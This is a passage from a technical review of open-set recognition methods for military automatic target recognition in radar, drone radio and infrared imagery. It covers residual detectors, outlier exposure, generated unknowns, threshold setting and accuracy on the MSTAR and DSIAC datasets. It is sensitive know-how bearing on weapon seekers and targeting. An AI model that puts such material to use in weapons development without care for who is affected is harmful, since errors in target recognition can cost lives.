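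Gaussian mixtures are a compromise between the two. They model the features as a weighted sum of several bell-shaped clouds,

$$p(h)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m\,\mathcal N(h;\mu_m,\Sigma_m),$$

and reject images whose density $p(h)$ is low. This suits vehicles whose front and side views form separate clusters, since a single cloud would have its centre in the empty space between them. Hill, whose work Flynn and colleagues cite, applied mixtures to SAMPLE+, which adds MSTAR vehicles to SAMPLE. The 2024 study compared several pipelines that take features from intermediate layers, reduce their number by varying amounts and then apply a detector. It used no unknown images to build the pipelines and tested them on both clutter and confusers. Detection exceeded the baseline by more than ten percentage points.

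### Standardised residuals

Lee and Kim propose comparing feature vectors in pairs. They shift and scale each vector $h$ to have mean 0 and variance 1, which gives $v$, and subtract the vector of a training image from that of the new image:

$$r=v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{train}},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(r)=2(1-\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two vectors. If the new image shows the same type as the training image, $\rho$ should be near 1 and the residual $r$ should vary little. With $\rho=0.9$ the variance is 0.2, and with $\rho=0$ it is 2. An unknown vehicle should produce large residuals against every known type.

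The same formula links squared difference to correlation in template matching, so the simplest residual detector is a template matcher that works on features. The formula also implies that the variance of a residual contains no information that the correlation lacks, which explains one of Lee and Kim's results. Measuring the correlation between features directly gave an average AUROC of 81.4% over five class splits, and combining the correlation and spread of the residuals gave 81.3%.

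They also fed the residuals into existing detectors instead of the features. The table shows the AUROC for five splits of the ten MSTAR types, each with a quarter of the usual training images.

| Withheld types | OpenMax | OpenMax on residuals | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis on residuals | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D7, T62, T72, ZIL131, ZSU-23-4 | 74% | 83% | 91% | 87% | 88% |
| 2S1, BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60, BTR70 | 62% | 65% | 45% | 63% | 63% |
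| BMP2, BTR70, D7, ZIL131, ZSU-23-4 | 64% | 83% | 72% | 81% | 84% |
| 2S1, BMP2, BTR70 | 62% | 87% | 46% | 87% | 91% |
| All except 2S1, BMP2 and BRDM2 | 88% | 91% | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| Average | 70% | 82% | 69% | 83% | 84% |

Residuals raised the average AUROC of OpenMax and the Mahalanobis detector by 12 and 13 points, but only to about the level that nearest neighbours reached on ordinary features. They lowered the AUROC of nearest neighbours by 3 to 5 points in all five splits. The OpenMax figures for the second and fourth splits are identical, at 61.52%, which might be a copying error. Lee and Kim did not optimise the scaling factor they use to combine scores from different types, and they warn that the AUROC may vary significantly with it.

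No detector did well when the five vehicles in the second row were withheld. The Mahalanobis detector scored below 50%, so it tended to rate unknown vehicles as more familiar than known ones. In that split, the network had to separate a bulldozer, a lorry, two tanks and an anti-aircraft gun, so it may not have needed the features that distinguish armoured personnel carriers. Lee and Kim did not test this explanation.

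The nearest-neighbour AUROC also fell with less training data. With the first row's types withheld, it was 95% with all 1,784 training images, 88% with 448 and 60% with 90. Filling such a gap with simulated images introduces a change of conditions as well as a change of type.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Lee and Kim set their thresholds without any unknown images. Each known type's threshold is the highest value that its training images reach, and the system rejects a test image only if it exceeds the threshold for every type. This rule failed in opposite ways in different detectors.

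With all the training images and the first row's types withheld, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 93%. At its threshold, it accepted 99% of the known vehicles but also 91% of the unknown ones. Using residuals raised the AUROC to 97%, but the detector still accepted 83% of the unknown vehicles. With a tenth of the training images, the AUROC on ordinary features was 85%, but the detector rejected all the unknown vehicles and 98% of the known ones.

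The covariance matrix is a likely cause of the second failure. For 128 features it has 8,256 separate entries, and 180 training images are far too few to estimate them. Training images then lie closer to their class mean than new images of the same type do, which makes the threshold too strict. Overfitting has the same effect and may have affected OpenMax in the quarter-data test, where the method rejected 98% of the unknown vehicles in the first row but accepted only 33% of the known ones.

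Validation images not used in training or fitting would give a more realistic threshold for known types, but they still could not show how many unknown vehicles would pass it.

In the same test, nearest neighbours accepted 63% of the known vehicles and 10% of the unknown ones, almost the same as the 65% and 10% that Zelnio, Ross and Bryant reported for template matching with confuser and score models. The vehicles and procedures differ, so these results do not show which method is better, but a learned feature space does not necessarily make a detector much better than the older method.

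Some other studies did use unknown images to set thresholds:

| Study | Source of the threshold | Unknown images used to set it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim, softmax plots | Best accuracy on all test images | Yes |
| Lee and Kim, feature and residual detectors | Highest value among training images | No |
| Flynn and colleagues | Best point on a curve computed with confusers | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Set by hand, separately for each method | Not explained |
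| Zhao and colleagues | Fixed at 0.5 | None reported |

Flynn and colleagues plotted the share of confusers caught against the share of targets wrongly flagged at each threshold, and chose the threshold where the difference between the two was largest. This is a reasonable way to summarise an experiment, but it assumes that an engineer already has images of the vehicles the system should reject as unknown. The resulting accuracy is a best case for those confusers.

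Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Set Recognition Approach for SAR Targets Using Only Classification Scores*, modelled the distribution of a score during training and derived the rejection threshold from that model. They reported improved open-set recognition on MSTAR. The threshold reflects only the known types, which are the only ones a system builder can count on having data for.

### Which gains survive a change of split

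None of these results shows a gain over a plain softmax threshold larger than the spread between class splits. Lee and Kim varied the split but reported no AUROC for softmax. The 13-point advantage of the raw-score threshold over OpenMax comes from one choice of withheld types. In Lee and Kim's table, a single detector's AUROC varied by 26 to 47 points from split to split, far more than the average gain from residuals. They picked the five splits themselves, so this spread is only a rough guide to what random splits would give.

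The spread matters most for predicting how a detector will handle a new set of unknown vehicles. Comparing two detectors on the same splits is a fairer way to rank them. Nearest neighbours beat ordinary OpenMax on all five splits, by 2 to 30 points, and OpenMax on residuals also beat it on all five. If nearest neighbours and ordinary OpenMax were equally good and the splits were independent, nearest neighbours would win all five only once in 32 experiments. The splits share vehicles, so the evidence is weaker than that, but it still favours nearest neighbours over ordinary OpenMax on these images.

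Counting the withheld types does not capture how difficult a split is. The usual measure is openness, which *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* defines as

$$\text{openness}=1-\sqrt{\frac{2K_{\text{train}}}{K_{\text{train}}+K_{\text{test}}}},$$

where $K_{\text{train}}$ and $K_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of types in training and testing. The first three splits in Lee and Kim's table all have five known types out of ten and an openness of 0.18, yet the nearest-neighbour AUROC ranges from 63% to 88%. Which vehicles are missing mattered more than how many.

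The unknowns in a test can also differ from the known classes much more than an unlisted vehicle would. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), for example, compares radar images with photographs of small objects and with random noise. High scores on such inputs would be weak evidence that a detector can tell a BTR70 from a BTR60. *SABRE* questions the common assumption that a detector that works well on a benchmark will work equally well in deployment.

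The ground around the vehicles may also have affected the MSTAR results. Lee and Kim argue that subtracting one feature vector from another cancels the clutter that both images share. But Shaya's tests with the vehicle blanked out showed that the clutter in MSTAR differs between types. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on this clutter more than the network pretrained on photographs did. It named 79.2% of the blanked-out MSTAR images correctly, about six points more than the other network.

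A simple control would repeat a held-out class test with every vehicle blanked out. If the AUROC stayed well above 50%, part of the apparent ability to recognise unknown vehicles would come from the ground in the images. Lee and Kim's experiments did not include this control.

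## Training radar classifiers on stand-ins for the unknown

A post-hoc detector has to use features that the network learned from known types alone. Training the network on images from outside those types as well can give it features that separate known types from everything else, but nobody has images of every vehicle a sensor might detect. Sisti and Bennette (2022), in *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition*, divide open-set methods into those that need a suitable feature space and those that learn one. They note that a suitable space is hard to find, so engineers often have to train a network to learn one, and that images from outside the known types can help. They compare ways of obtaining such images and make recommendations for radar and overhead imagery.

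Stand-in images represent the unknown objects that the system will meet later. Engineers can take them from unrelated collections, gather them where the system operates, or generate them by computer. Fang and colleagues proved that a method cannot learn what unknown types look like from known types alone, so any choice of stand-ins is a guess. A test of a method trained on stand-ins is therefore informative only if we know how closely they resembled the unknown objects in the test.

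### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced the basic technique in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). The network trains on labelled images of the known types and, at the same time, on unlabelled images of other things, called outliers. It learns to name the known types as usual, and to spread its probability evenly over all types when it sees an outlier. For a classifier with $K$ types, the training minimises

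$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{known}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(\tilde x)\Bigr].$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy for the correct type $y$. The second term is smallest when every type gets exactly $1/K$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With seven types, the unweighted second term is 3.96 for an outlier that gets 94% for one type and 1% for each of the others, and 1.95 for an even split of about 14% each. After training, the system can use the same softmax threshold as before, because the network now has low confidence on at least some unfamiliar images.

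Hendrycks and colleagues trained the network on outliers that differed from the unknowns in their tests, since a designer would rarely know the real unknowns in advance. They found that what the network learned from the outliers carried over to kinds of unknown it had never seen. Many later methods build on this result, and *Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (2025) describes the state of the art as largely based on outlier exposure.

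The even split treats every outlier as equally different from every known type, although a photograph of a van has more in common with a lorry than with a frog. *AOE* (2026) revises these labels, in one version by replacing them with a distribution softened by temperature scaling. With CIFAR-10 as the known types and a threshold that accepts 95% of known photographs, the revised labels reduced the false acceptance rate from 19.8% to 17.4% for unknown photographs similar to the known ones, and from 13.1% to 10.6% for dissimilar ones.

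### The Air Force Research Laboratory experiment

An army may have only a handful of radar images of a new vehicle type. In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), Inkawhich, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tested outlier exposure with one to 25 labelled MSTAR images per type.

Training had two stages. In the first, a network learned general radar features from about 100,000 unlabelled chips drawn from eight public collections. About 90% of the chips showed ship-like objects, and none showed an MSTAR vehicle. The training method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each chip, for example by cropping it or adding noise, and teaches the network to give the two copies similar features and different chips dissimilar ones. In the second stage, Inkawhich froze this network and trained a small classifier on its features, using the few labelled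 MSTAR images as the known types and the same 100,000 chips as outliers, with $\lambda=0.5$. Inkawhich calls this outlier exposure nearly a "free lunch" because the chips were already available.

For the hardest test, Inkawhich picked seven of the ten MSTAR types at random as the known types and used the other three as unknowns. Each figure averages 250 random runs, so it depends much less on which types were withheld than results from the single splits in many other studies. The other unknowns were random noise, MNIST handwritten digits, and simulated radar images of vehicles on three backgrounds. None of them were among the outliers. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

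| Unknown images in the test | 5 examples per type, ordinary training | 5 examples, outlier exposure | 25 examples, ordinary training | 25 examples, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld MSTAR vehicles | 64.1 | 67.2 | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| Simulated vehicles, road | 56.3 | 95.9 | 68.3 | 97.3 |
| Simulated vehicles, "medium" background | 50.8 | 90.5 | 61.2 | 93.6 |
| Simulated vehicles, grass | 40.3 | 87.0 | 52.5 | 87.2 |
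| Random noise | 27.0 | 99.5 | 21.3 | 99.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 15.5 | 95.8 | 22.2 | 95.8 |

The AUROC of 22% for digits means that the ordinary classifier is more confident about a random image of a known vehicle than about a random digit only 22% of the time. In the other 78% of pairs, it is more confident that the digit is a military vehicle. Guessing would give 50%, so confidence does help separate digits from known vehicles, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the rule to reject images with high confidence would raise the AUROC for digits to 78%, but it would lower the AUROC for withheld vehicles from 82% to 18%, and the system would reject the known vehicles it recognises best.

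If the scores of known and unknown images follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that keeps 95% of the known vehicles would accept more than 99% of the digits before exposure and about 21% after it. Inkawhich found the ordinary classifier's behaviour surprising and left the explanation to later work. Hein and colleagues' finding that ordinary networks can become very confident far from their training data may explain it, since digits lie far from any radar chip.

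Exposure helped far less with the withheld vehicles. Under the same bell-curve assumption, raising the AUROC from 82% to 84% lowers the share of withheld vehicles that pass the threshold from about 64% to 59%. In the earlier example of an area with 20 targets and 1,000 other vehicles, the classifier would still wrongly accept about 590 vehicles.

The ship chips resembled neither the digits nor the withheld vehicles, yet they helped greatly with the digits. This is probably because a classifier that learns to be unsure about anything unlike the labelled MSTAR chips will also be unsure about digits. But training on ships gives it no reason to learn how a T72 differs from a T62. The ship chips also came from other sensors, so the classifier could learn to lower its confidence on them by detecting differences between radars. A withheld vehicle recorded by the MSTAR radar would not show those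 differences.

Adding training images of the known types improved the rejection of withheld vehicles much more than adding outliers did. With outlier exposure, the AUROC rose from 67% to 84% as the number of examples per type increased from five to 25. Exposure raised the AUROC by at most 6 points, at ten examples per type. This fits Vaze and colleagues' finding that networks that classify known types more accurately also tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones.

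The gains on simulated vehicles are harder to interpret. One of the eight collections holds radar data on civilian vehicles, so some of the outliers may have resembled the simulated ones. Simulated images can also differ from measured ones in ways unrelated to the vehicle, which could make them easier to reject than images of a real lorry.

Exposure had little effect on how well the classifier named the known types. With all ten MSTAR types as known, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 89.3% with 25 examples of each type and rose from 59.2% to 60.5% with five. Inkawhich acknowledges that the detection results leave room for improvement but still urges designers to use this kind of training, and notes that they could add any images they have that resemble the expected task to the pool of outliers. In the experiment, a threshold strict enough to reject withheld vehicles also rejected most known vehicles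 seen from a much steeper angle.

### Outliers altered to look familiar

Two years earlier, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, had used a harder form of exposure. Their method, adversarial outlier exposure, alters each outlier before the network trains on it. It looks for the small change to the pixels that moves the network furthest from an even split, and then trains the network to give an even split anyway. The known images get similar treatment, so the network has to name them correctly despite the worst small change. In outline, the objective is

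$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\bigl(f(x+\delta),y\bigr)\Bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\bigl(f(\tilde x+\delta),u\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $L$ is cross-entropy, $u$ is the even split, $\delta$ is the change to the pixels and $\epsilon$ limits its size.

Small changes to each pixel can add up to a large change in a network's output because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a network separates two types by a weighted sum over a 64-by-64 chip, with weights of about 0.02 in size and pixel values between 0 and 1. Shifting each pixel by 0.02 in the direction that favours type A raises A's score relative to the other type's by 4,096 × 0.02 × 0.02, or about 1.6. An image that started at 50% for each type now gets 84% for type A, although it looks almost the same. A network that stays unsure after such a change should also stay unsure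 about images somewhat closer to the known types than the original outliers were.

On the SAMPLE set, Inkawhich and colleagues found that the method nearly doubled detection performance in key settings and did especially well when all the training images of the known types were simulated. Inkawhich's doctoral thesis, *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods* (2021), explains that simulated training data matter because real radar images are expensive to collect, and reports that the method can also improve accuracy on the known types.

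How much a near-doubling matters depends on the baseline. An AUROC can nearly double only if the baseline was little better than guessing, and a detection rate at a fixed threshold could double from 10% to 20% and still be poor. Camus and colleagues also warn that SAMPLE is an easy dataset.

The thesis describes the outliers as a diverse sampling of unfamiliar data, so the team did not choose them to match particular unknown vehicles. The tests covered unknowns at several degrees of similarity, including types withheld from SAMPLE, and the thesis concludes that the trained systems reliably reject closely related types. That is a stronger result than the two-point gain on withheld vehicles in the 2023 experiment. The two studies differ in image set, number of training images and form of exposure, so the comparison does not show that altering the outliers caused the stronger result.

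### Images collected where the system operates

Stand-ins will resemble the real unknowns most closely if they come from the place where the classifier is used. Inkawhich, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Learning from the Deployment Environment*, proposed a system that collects a small set of images from its surroundings after it enters service. Engineers then use these images to update the network. The team tested the system on scenes in satellite photographs and on vehicles in radar images. With only tens or hundreds of collected images, it became much better at detecting the hardest unknowns, those most similar to the known types. The team's new methods for training the network before deployment also helped, and combining them with the updates worked better than either alone.

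Training a network to reject other vehicles found in the area is the neural counterpart of adding confuser models to a template library. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 other vehicles were one model of lorry that the system always accepted as a target. A few dozen images of that lorry could teach the network to reject it, removing up to 100 wrong acceptances. The same images might do little to help it reject a bulldozer that arrives the following week or the different lorries in the next province.

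A person or an algorithm also has to decide which of the collected images show unknown objects. If the network sorts them by its own confidence, the unknown vehicles it most confidently mistakes for targets are labeled as known targets, and the update reinforces the mistake. Inkawhich and colleagues found that the rules for adding and removing images and the size of each update step were both critical. A drone that watches the same roads for weeks could build such a library, but a missile in flight could not. Reconnaissance of the area could supply images to the missile's classifier before launch.

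### Generated unknowns and an extra class

Using generated images as stand-ins for unknown targets avoids collecting more images. A generative adversarial network trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, against a discriminator, which tries to tell these fakes from real images. In *Threshold-Free Adaptive Open-Set Classifier for SAR Target Recognition*, Li, Ren and colleagues also used the discriminator as the classifier. It sorts images into $K+1$ classes, the $K$ known types plus "unknown", and learns to label every fake "unknown".

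The generator scores well when the discriminator classifies its fakes as real images of a known type. Without a further constraint, it might produce the same convincing image repeatedly, so Li and colleagues added a term that pushes apart two fakes made for the same type from different random numbers. At test time, the system labels an image "unknown" whenever the extra class has the highest probability, so the engineer doesn't have to set a threshold.

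The mix of training images still acts as one. Let $k(x)$ be the density of real images of the known types at $x$, $g(x)$ the density of the fakes, and $n$ the number of fakes for each real image. An ideal classifier trained on this mix gives

$$P(\text{unknown}\mid x)=\frac{n\,g(x)}{n\,g(x)+k(x)}.$$

If the generator were perfect, the fakes would have the same density as the real images, and the classifier would give every known vehicle a 50% chance of being unknown at $n=1$ and 67% at $n=2$. At $n=2$, the system would therefore reject every target. The method needs a somewhat imperfect generator, whose fakes fall around the known types instead of on top of them, and $n$ helps determine where the boundary between known and unknown lies.

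Li and colleagues trained on seven MSTAR types and withheld the BMP2, BTR70 and T72. Their method's overall accuracy, which counts both known vehicles named correctly and unknown ones rejected, was 91.7%, compared with 86.4% for the best competing method and 69.6% for OpenMax. On SAMPLE, with seven known and three withheld types, their method scored 95.6%, the best competing method 91.3% and OpenMax 80.8%. Their method stayed ahead as they cut the number of known types from seven to three.

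The five-point lead on MSTAR is not much larger than the differences between laboratories testing the same method. The earlier study of reciprocal point learning withheld the same three vehicles and reported 73.7% for OpenMax, four points more than Li and colleagues found. Other studies also withheld these vehicles, so a different choice might change the ranking of methods. Liu and colleagues add that success under MSTAR's ideal collection conditions cannot show that the recognition problem is solved.

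Li and colleagues did not measure whether their fakes resembled the withheld vehicles. The generator learned only from the seven known types, including the T62, a close relative of the withheld T72. Slightly wrong versions of a T62 may well be useful stand-ins for a T72. The fakes are probably less likely to resemble a vehicle with no relative in the training set, although such a vehicle should also be easier to reject.

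Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, simulate unknowns without modelling a particular vehicle. They use a multivariate normal distribution, which the Mahalanobis detector also assumes, to generate low-probability points near the boundaries between types, and then add noise to them. They report significantly better results than existing methods on several radar image sets. The simulated points should resemble the hardest unknowns if unknown vehicles fall in the low-probability regions between types. Lee and Kim's MSTAR results give reason to doubt that they do, because in some splits a detector scored the withheld armoured vehicles as more familiar than the known ones.

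### Pulling each known type into a tight cluster

Training can also leave more room for unknowns by packing the known types closer together. A common way to do this adds a penalty for the distance between each image's features $h(x)$ and the centre $\mu_y$ of its type:

$$L_{\text{cluster}}=\tfrac12\sum_{(x,y)}\|h(x)-\mu_y\|^2.$$

Suppose the images of a known vehicle type lie up to 6 units from their centre, and an unknown vehicle lies 5 units from it. A distance limit that keeps every known image also accepts the unknown vehicle. If training shrinks the known cluster to a radius of 1.5 and the unknown vehicle ends up 3 units from the centre, a limit of 1.5 separates them.

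Tighter clustering can also pull an unknown vehicle towards the centre of a known class. A howitzer, for example, moves towards the tank centre if it has the features that the network uses to recognise tanks. Clustering should therefore help most against unknowns that lack the features the network relies on, which are easier to detect anyway.

Li and colleagues included a penalty of this kind, but with a single centre shared by all the known types. It pulls real images towards that centre and pushes the fakes at least a set margin further out, while the classification term keeps the types apart. They did not test the penalty separately, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from it.

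### Drones

Drone recognition gives these ideas a test on other signals. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, identify drones by the radio signals that they exchange with their operators. The method uses a clustering loss that works on pairs of signals instead of centres. If $v_i$ is the feature vector of signal $i$, scaled to length one, and $P_i$ is the set of other signals from the same drone type, then the standard form of this loss is

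$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot v_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\ne i}e^{v_i\cdot v_a/\tau}}.$$

The loss falls when a signal's features point in the same direction as those of its own type and away from those of other types. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much weight the loss gives to the most similar features from other types.

The team then trained a generator to imitate unknown signals and kept only the fakes that the trained network misclassified. They retrained only the last layer on the real signals and these fakes, then applied a Weibull correction like OpenMax's. With 25 drone types, accuracy was 95.1% on the closed-set test and 96.1% on the open-set test.

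Those figures are high, but a drone's radio link has a designed pattern of timing and modulation, which the team regards as an intrinsic signature of the drone's type, while a tank has no such deliberate signature in a radar image. Gao and colleagues note that an older method combining OpenMax with generated unknowns improved results on monochrome image sets but brought no significant gain on natural images. The fakes in the drone study came from a generator trained on known drones, so again their match to the unknown ones was indirect.

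Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, used generated data that covered the unknown types much more directly. Their simulated receiver picks up mobile-phone signals reflected from a drone, whose spinning blades shift the frequency of the echo in a regular rhythm. The generator takes the number of rotors, the blade length and the rotation speed as inputs, and two extra penalties apply when a generated signal departs from the frequency shift and rhythm that those numbers imply. For example, a racing drone with two-bladed rotors turning 180 to 250 times a second should produce 360 to 500 blade passes a second.

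The team first trained the network on about 100,000 generated signals, covering one to six rotors, blades of 5 to 25 cm and rotor speeds of 50 to 300 turns a second. These ranges include the two drones the team withheld as unknowns, a racing drone and the six-rotor Matrice 600. But the team never labelled the generated signals "unknown". It used them to shape the network's features, and a separate detector then learned the boundary around the known types. The table compares this method's AUROC with that of an ordinary generator, which receives only the name of the drone type.

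| Withheld drones | Ordinary generator | Physics-informed generator |
|---|---|---|
| Racing drone | 47.1% | 24.5% |
| Racing drone, Matrice 600 | 63.0% | 48.9% |
| Racing drone, Matrice 600, fixed-wing drone | 30.1% | 56.4% |

Even the best of these figures is close to guessing. At 24.5%, the detector rated the unknown racing drone as more familiar than a known target in about three out of four pairs. In a separate comparison that withheld the same two drones as the middle row, the physics-informed generator reached 55.7% and the ordinary one 45.5%, reversing their order. The variation between runs therefore seems to be as large as the difference between the methods.

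Kulhandjian and Aslanyan attribute the mixed AUROC results to a tighter boundary around the known types, and argue that the relevant measure is how well the unknown drones separate into their own types. They measure this with the adjusted Rand index, which compares a computed grouping with the true one and is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. With two withheld drones, the index was 0.92 for the physics-informed generator and 0.07 for the ordinary one.

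The reply does not settle the question for a system that has to reject unknown objects. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a tighter boundary can lower it only by changing how objects rank by familiarity. Their procedure also groups drones only after the detector has flagged them as unknown. In the separate comparison, a network trained without generated signals scored 0.970 on the same index, and one trained with the physics-informed signals scored 0.965, so the generator preserved a separation that was already there.

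## Open-set tests on infrared and visible images

A thermal camera records less detail the farther away a vehicle is, whereas synthetic aperture radar can keep the same resolution at any distance. The infrared camera used for the DSIAC vehicle set has 640 pixels across a 3.4-degree field of view, according to Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025) in *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*. Each pixel therefore covers about 9 cm at 1,000 m and 28 cm at 3,000 m. Seen from the side, a seven-metre tank spans about 75 pixels at 1,000 m and 25 at 3,000 m.

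### A yes/no classifier for each type

The main public test of rejection on thermal images comes from Safaei and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory. They used eight DSIAC vehicle types, consisting of a pickup, a sport vehicle and six military vehicles, including the T72 and the BMP2, and randomly split them three times into five known and three unknown types. They cropped each vehicle from its frame, enlarged the crop to 224 by 224 pixels, and trained ResNet-18 networks on each range separately and on all ranges together.

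The network has an ordinary softmax classifier, which names the nearest known type, and five yes/no classifiers, one per known type. The yes/no classifier for type $i$ computes a weighted sum $f_i$ of the features and turns it into a probability:

$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f_i}}.$$

Unlike softmax probabilities, these five numbers don't have to add up to one, so all of them can be low for an image that fits no type. The system labels the image "unknown" if the yes/no classifier for the type with the highest softmax probability gives a probability below 0.9.

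For a training image of type $y$, the yes/no classifiers minimise

$$L=-\log p_y-\min_{i\ne y}\log(1-p_i).$$

The first term raises the probability for the correct type. The second lowers the probability for only the highest-scoring wrong type. Suppose an image of a T72 gets 0.7 from the T72 classifier, 0.4 from the BMP2 classifier and less than 0.1 from the rest. The loss is 0.36 + 0.51 = 0.87, and training raises the 0.7 and lowers the 0.4. If the loss included every wrong type, each classifier would be trained on about four "no" images for every "yes" image and would be biased towards "no".

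The "no" images used to train each yes/no classifier all show known vehicles. The T72 classifier learns to reject a BMP2, but it is not trained on lorries unless they are among the known types. Each classifier is also a single layer, so, unlike a template limit, it accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary in the feature space, including vehicles far from the training images of its type.

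### Rejection at longer range

The table gives the AUROC on thermal images in percent, with the standard deviation over the repeated runs.

| Range | Softmax threshold | Raw-score threshold | OpenMax | Yes/no classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 94.3 ± 0.9 | 94.6 ± 1.0 | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 96.3 ± 1.1 |
| 2,000 m | 94.9 ± 3.7 | 93.5 ± 5.4 | 93.4 ± 4.1 | 96.2 ± 1.7 |
| 3,000 m | 86.1 ± 7.1 | 83.7 ± 10.2 | 87.0 ± 6.2 | 87.5 ± 8.6 |
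| All three ranges | 92.0 ± 1.2 | 88.8 ± 1.7 | 90.8 ± 1.2 | 92.9 ± 2.3 |

All four methods held steady up to 2,000 m and then lost 6 to 10 points. If the scores for known and unknown vehicles follow bell curves of equal width, then at a threshold that keeps 95% of the known vehicles, the yes/no classifiers would accept about 20% of the unknown ones at 1,000 and 2,000 m but about half at 3,000 m. Safaei and colleagues attribute the drop to the target's smaller size in the image, which makes it hard for the network to learn even the features that separate the known types. The DSIAC images extend to 5,000 m, where the same tank would span only 15 pixels, but the published results stop at 3,000 m.

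The yes/no classifiers had the highest average AUROC at every range, but at 3,000 m they led OpenMax by half a point and the standard deviation was 8.6 points. That spread matters more than the ranking of the methods, because another choice of three unknown vehicles could plausibly give an AUROC of 79% or 96%. The gain also depended on the loss described above, because with an ordinary yes/no loss the AUROC over all ranges was 91.6%, slightly below that of the plain softmax threshold.

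On visible images, the yes/no classifiers scored 98.6%, 93.3% and 92.0% at the three ranges. These scores were higher than those on thermal images at 1,000 and 3,000 m but lower at 2,000 m.

### Why a 92% AUROC gives 78% accuracy

Safaei and colleagues also measured accuracy with six possible answers: the five known types and "unknown". This is closer to what a user would see. The table gives the results on thermal images.

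| Method | 1,000 m | 3,000 m | All three ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 82.8% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| Raw-score threshold | 73.8% | 75.8% | 72.1% |
| OpenMax | 83.2% | 81.6% | 81.4% |
| Yes/no classifiers | 88.6% | 83.3% | 86.4% |

Over all ranges, the softmax threshold had an AUROC of 92% but an accuracy of only 78%. Unlike the AUROC, accuracy depends on the chosen threshold and counts a T72 classified as a BMP2 as an error.

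A rough calculation shows that the two figures are compatible. It assumes that the scores follow bell curves of equal width and that the eight types are equally common, so five eighths of the test images show known vehicles. With an AUROC of 92%, the best threshold would accept 89% of the known vehicles and reject 77% of the unknown ones, so about 85% of the decisions would be right. If the network then misnamed one in eight of the known vehicles it accepted, accuracy would fall to 78%. A badly placed threshold would have a similar effect. Safaei and colleagues give the threshold for their own method but not for the softmax method, so the two causes cannot be separated.

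OpenMax shows the same gap between ranking and accuracy. Over all ranges, it had a lower AUROC than the softmax threshold, but its accuracy was three points higher. The yes/no classifiers beat softmax by less than one point in AUROC but by eight points in accuracy, so most of their advantage probably comes from a better threshold or better naming of known types.

An accuracy of 86% does not reveal the false acceptance rate either. With the same mix of vehicles, a system would score 86% if it named every known vehicle correctly but accepted 37% of the unknown ones. A second system would also score 86% if it rejected every unknown vehicle but got 22% of the known ones wrong. The first would be far more dangerous in a weapon, and the study does not report false acceptance rates.

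### Correct boxes and repeated frames

Safaei and colleagues cropped each vehicle using the correct box supplied with the data. A seeker has to find the vehicle first, and thermal detectors often fail at that step. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained several current detectors on public thermal images of drones, and the best one missed more than 40% of the drones. Misses were most common for very small targets, in cluttered urban scenes and during thermal crossover, when target and background look equally warm. Drones are smaller than tanks, so the figure does not carry over to vehicles. A detector that finds the vehicle may still draw a box that cuts off the gun barrel or includes hot ground, which gives the classifier a different image from those in the test.

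Cropping and enlarging also remove information about the vehicle's true size. A pickup and a tank fill the same 224-pixel frame, although a system with the range to the target could calculate that the tank is much longer.

The videos may have made the task easier. Each shows one vehicle driving two full circles over 1,800 frames, according to *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020), so the vehicle turns only 0.4 degrees between frames. If neighbouring frames end up in both the training and test sets, the test images of known vehicles are near copies of training images, and those vehicles will look more familiar than they would in the field. Safaei and colleagues do not explain how they divided the frames. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) avoided the problem by training and testing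 on different viewing directions.

That team also found that its detector, trained on DSIAC and simulated images, mistook a civilian sport vehicle for a BTR70 armoured personnel carrier in 57 infrared cases. Maps of the pixels that influenced each answer showed that the detector was relying on the car's hot bonnet. From certain angles, the bonnet appears where the BTR70's hot exhaust would be if the BTR70 faced roughly the opposite way. The team made the simulated car's surface more realistic, which shifted the detector's attention to the rest of the car and cut the errors to 24. This fix was possible only because the car was one of the known types. An unlisted car with a hot bonnet would have the same misleading feature, but the detector would not have been trained to use the rest of that car.

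### A second test on the same vehicles

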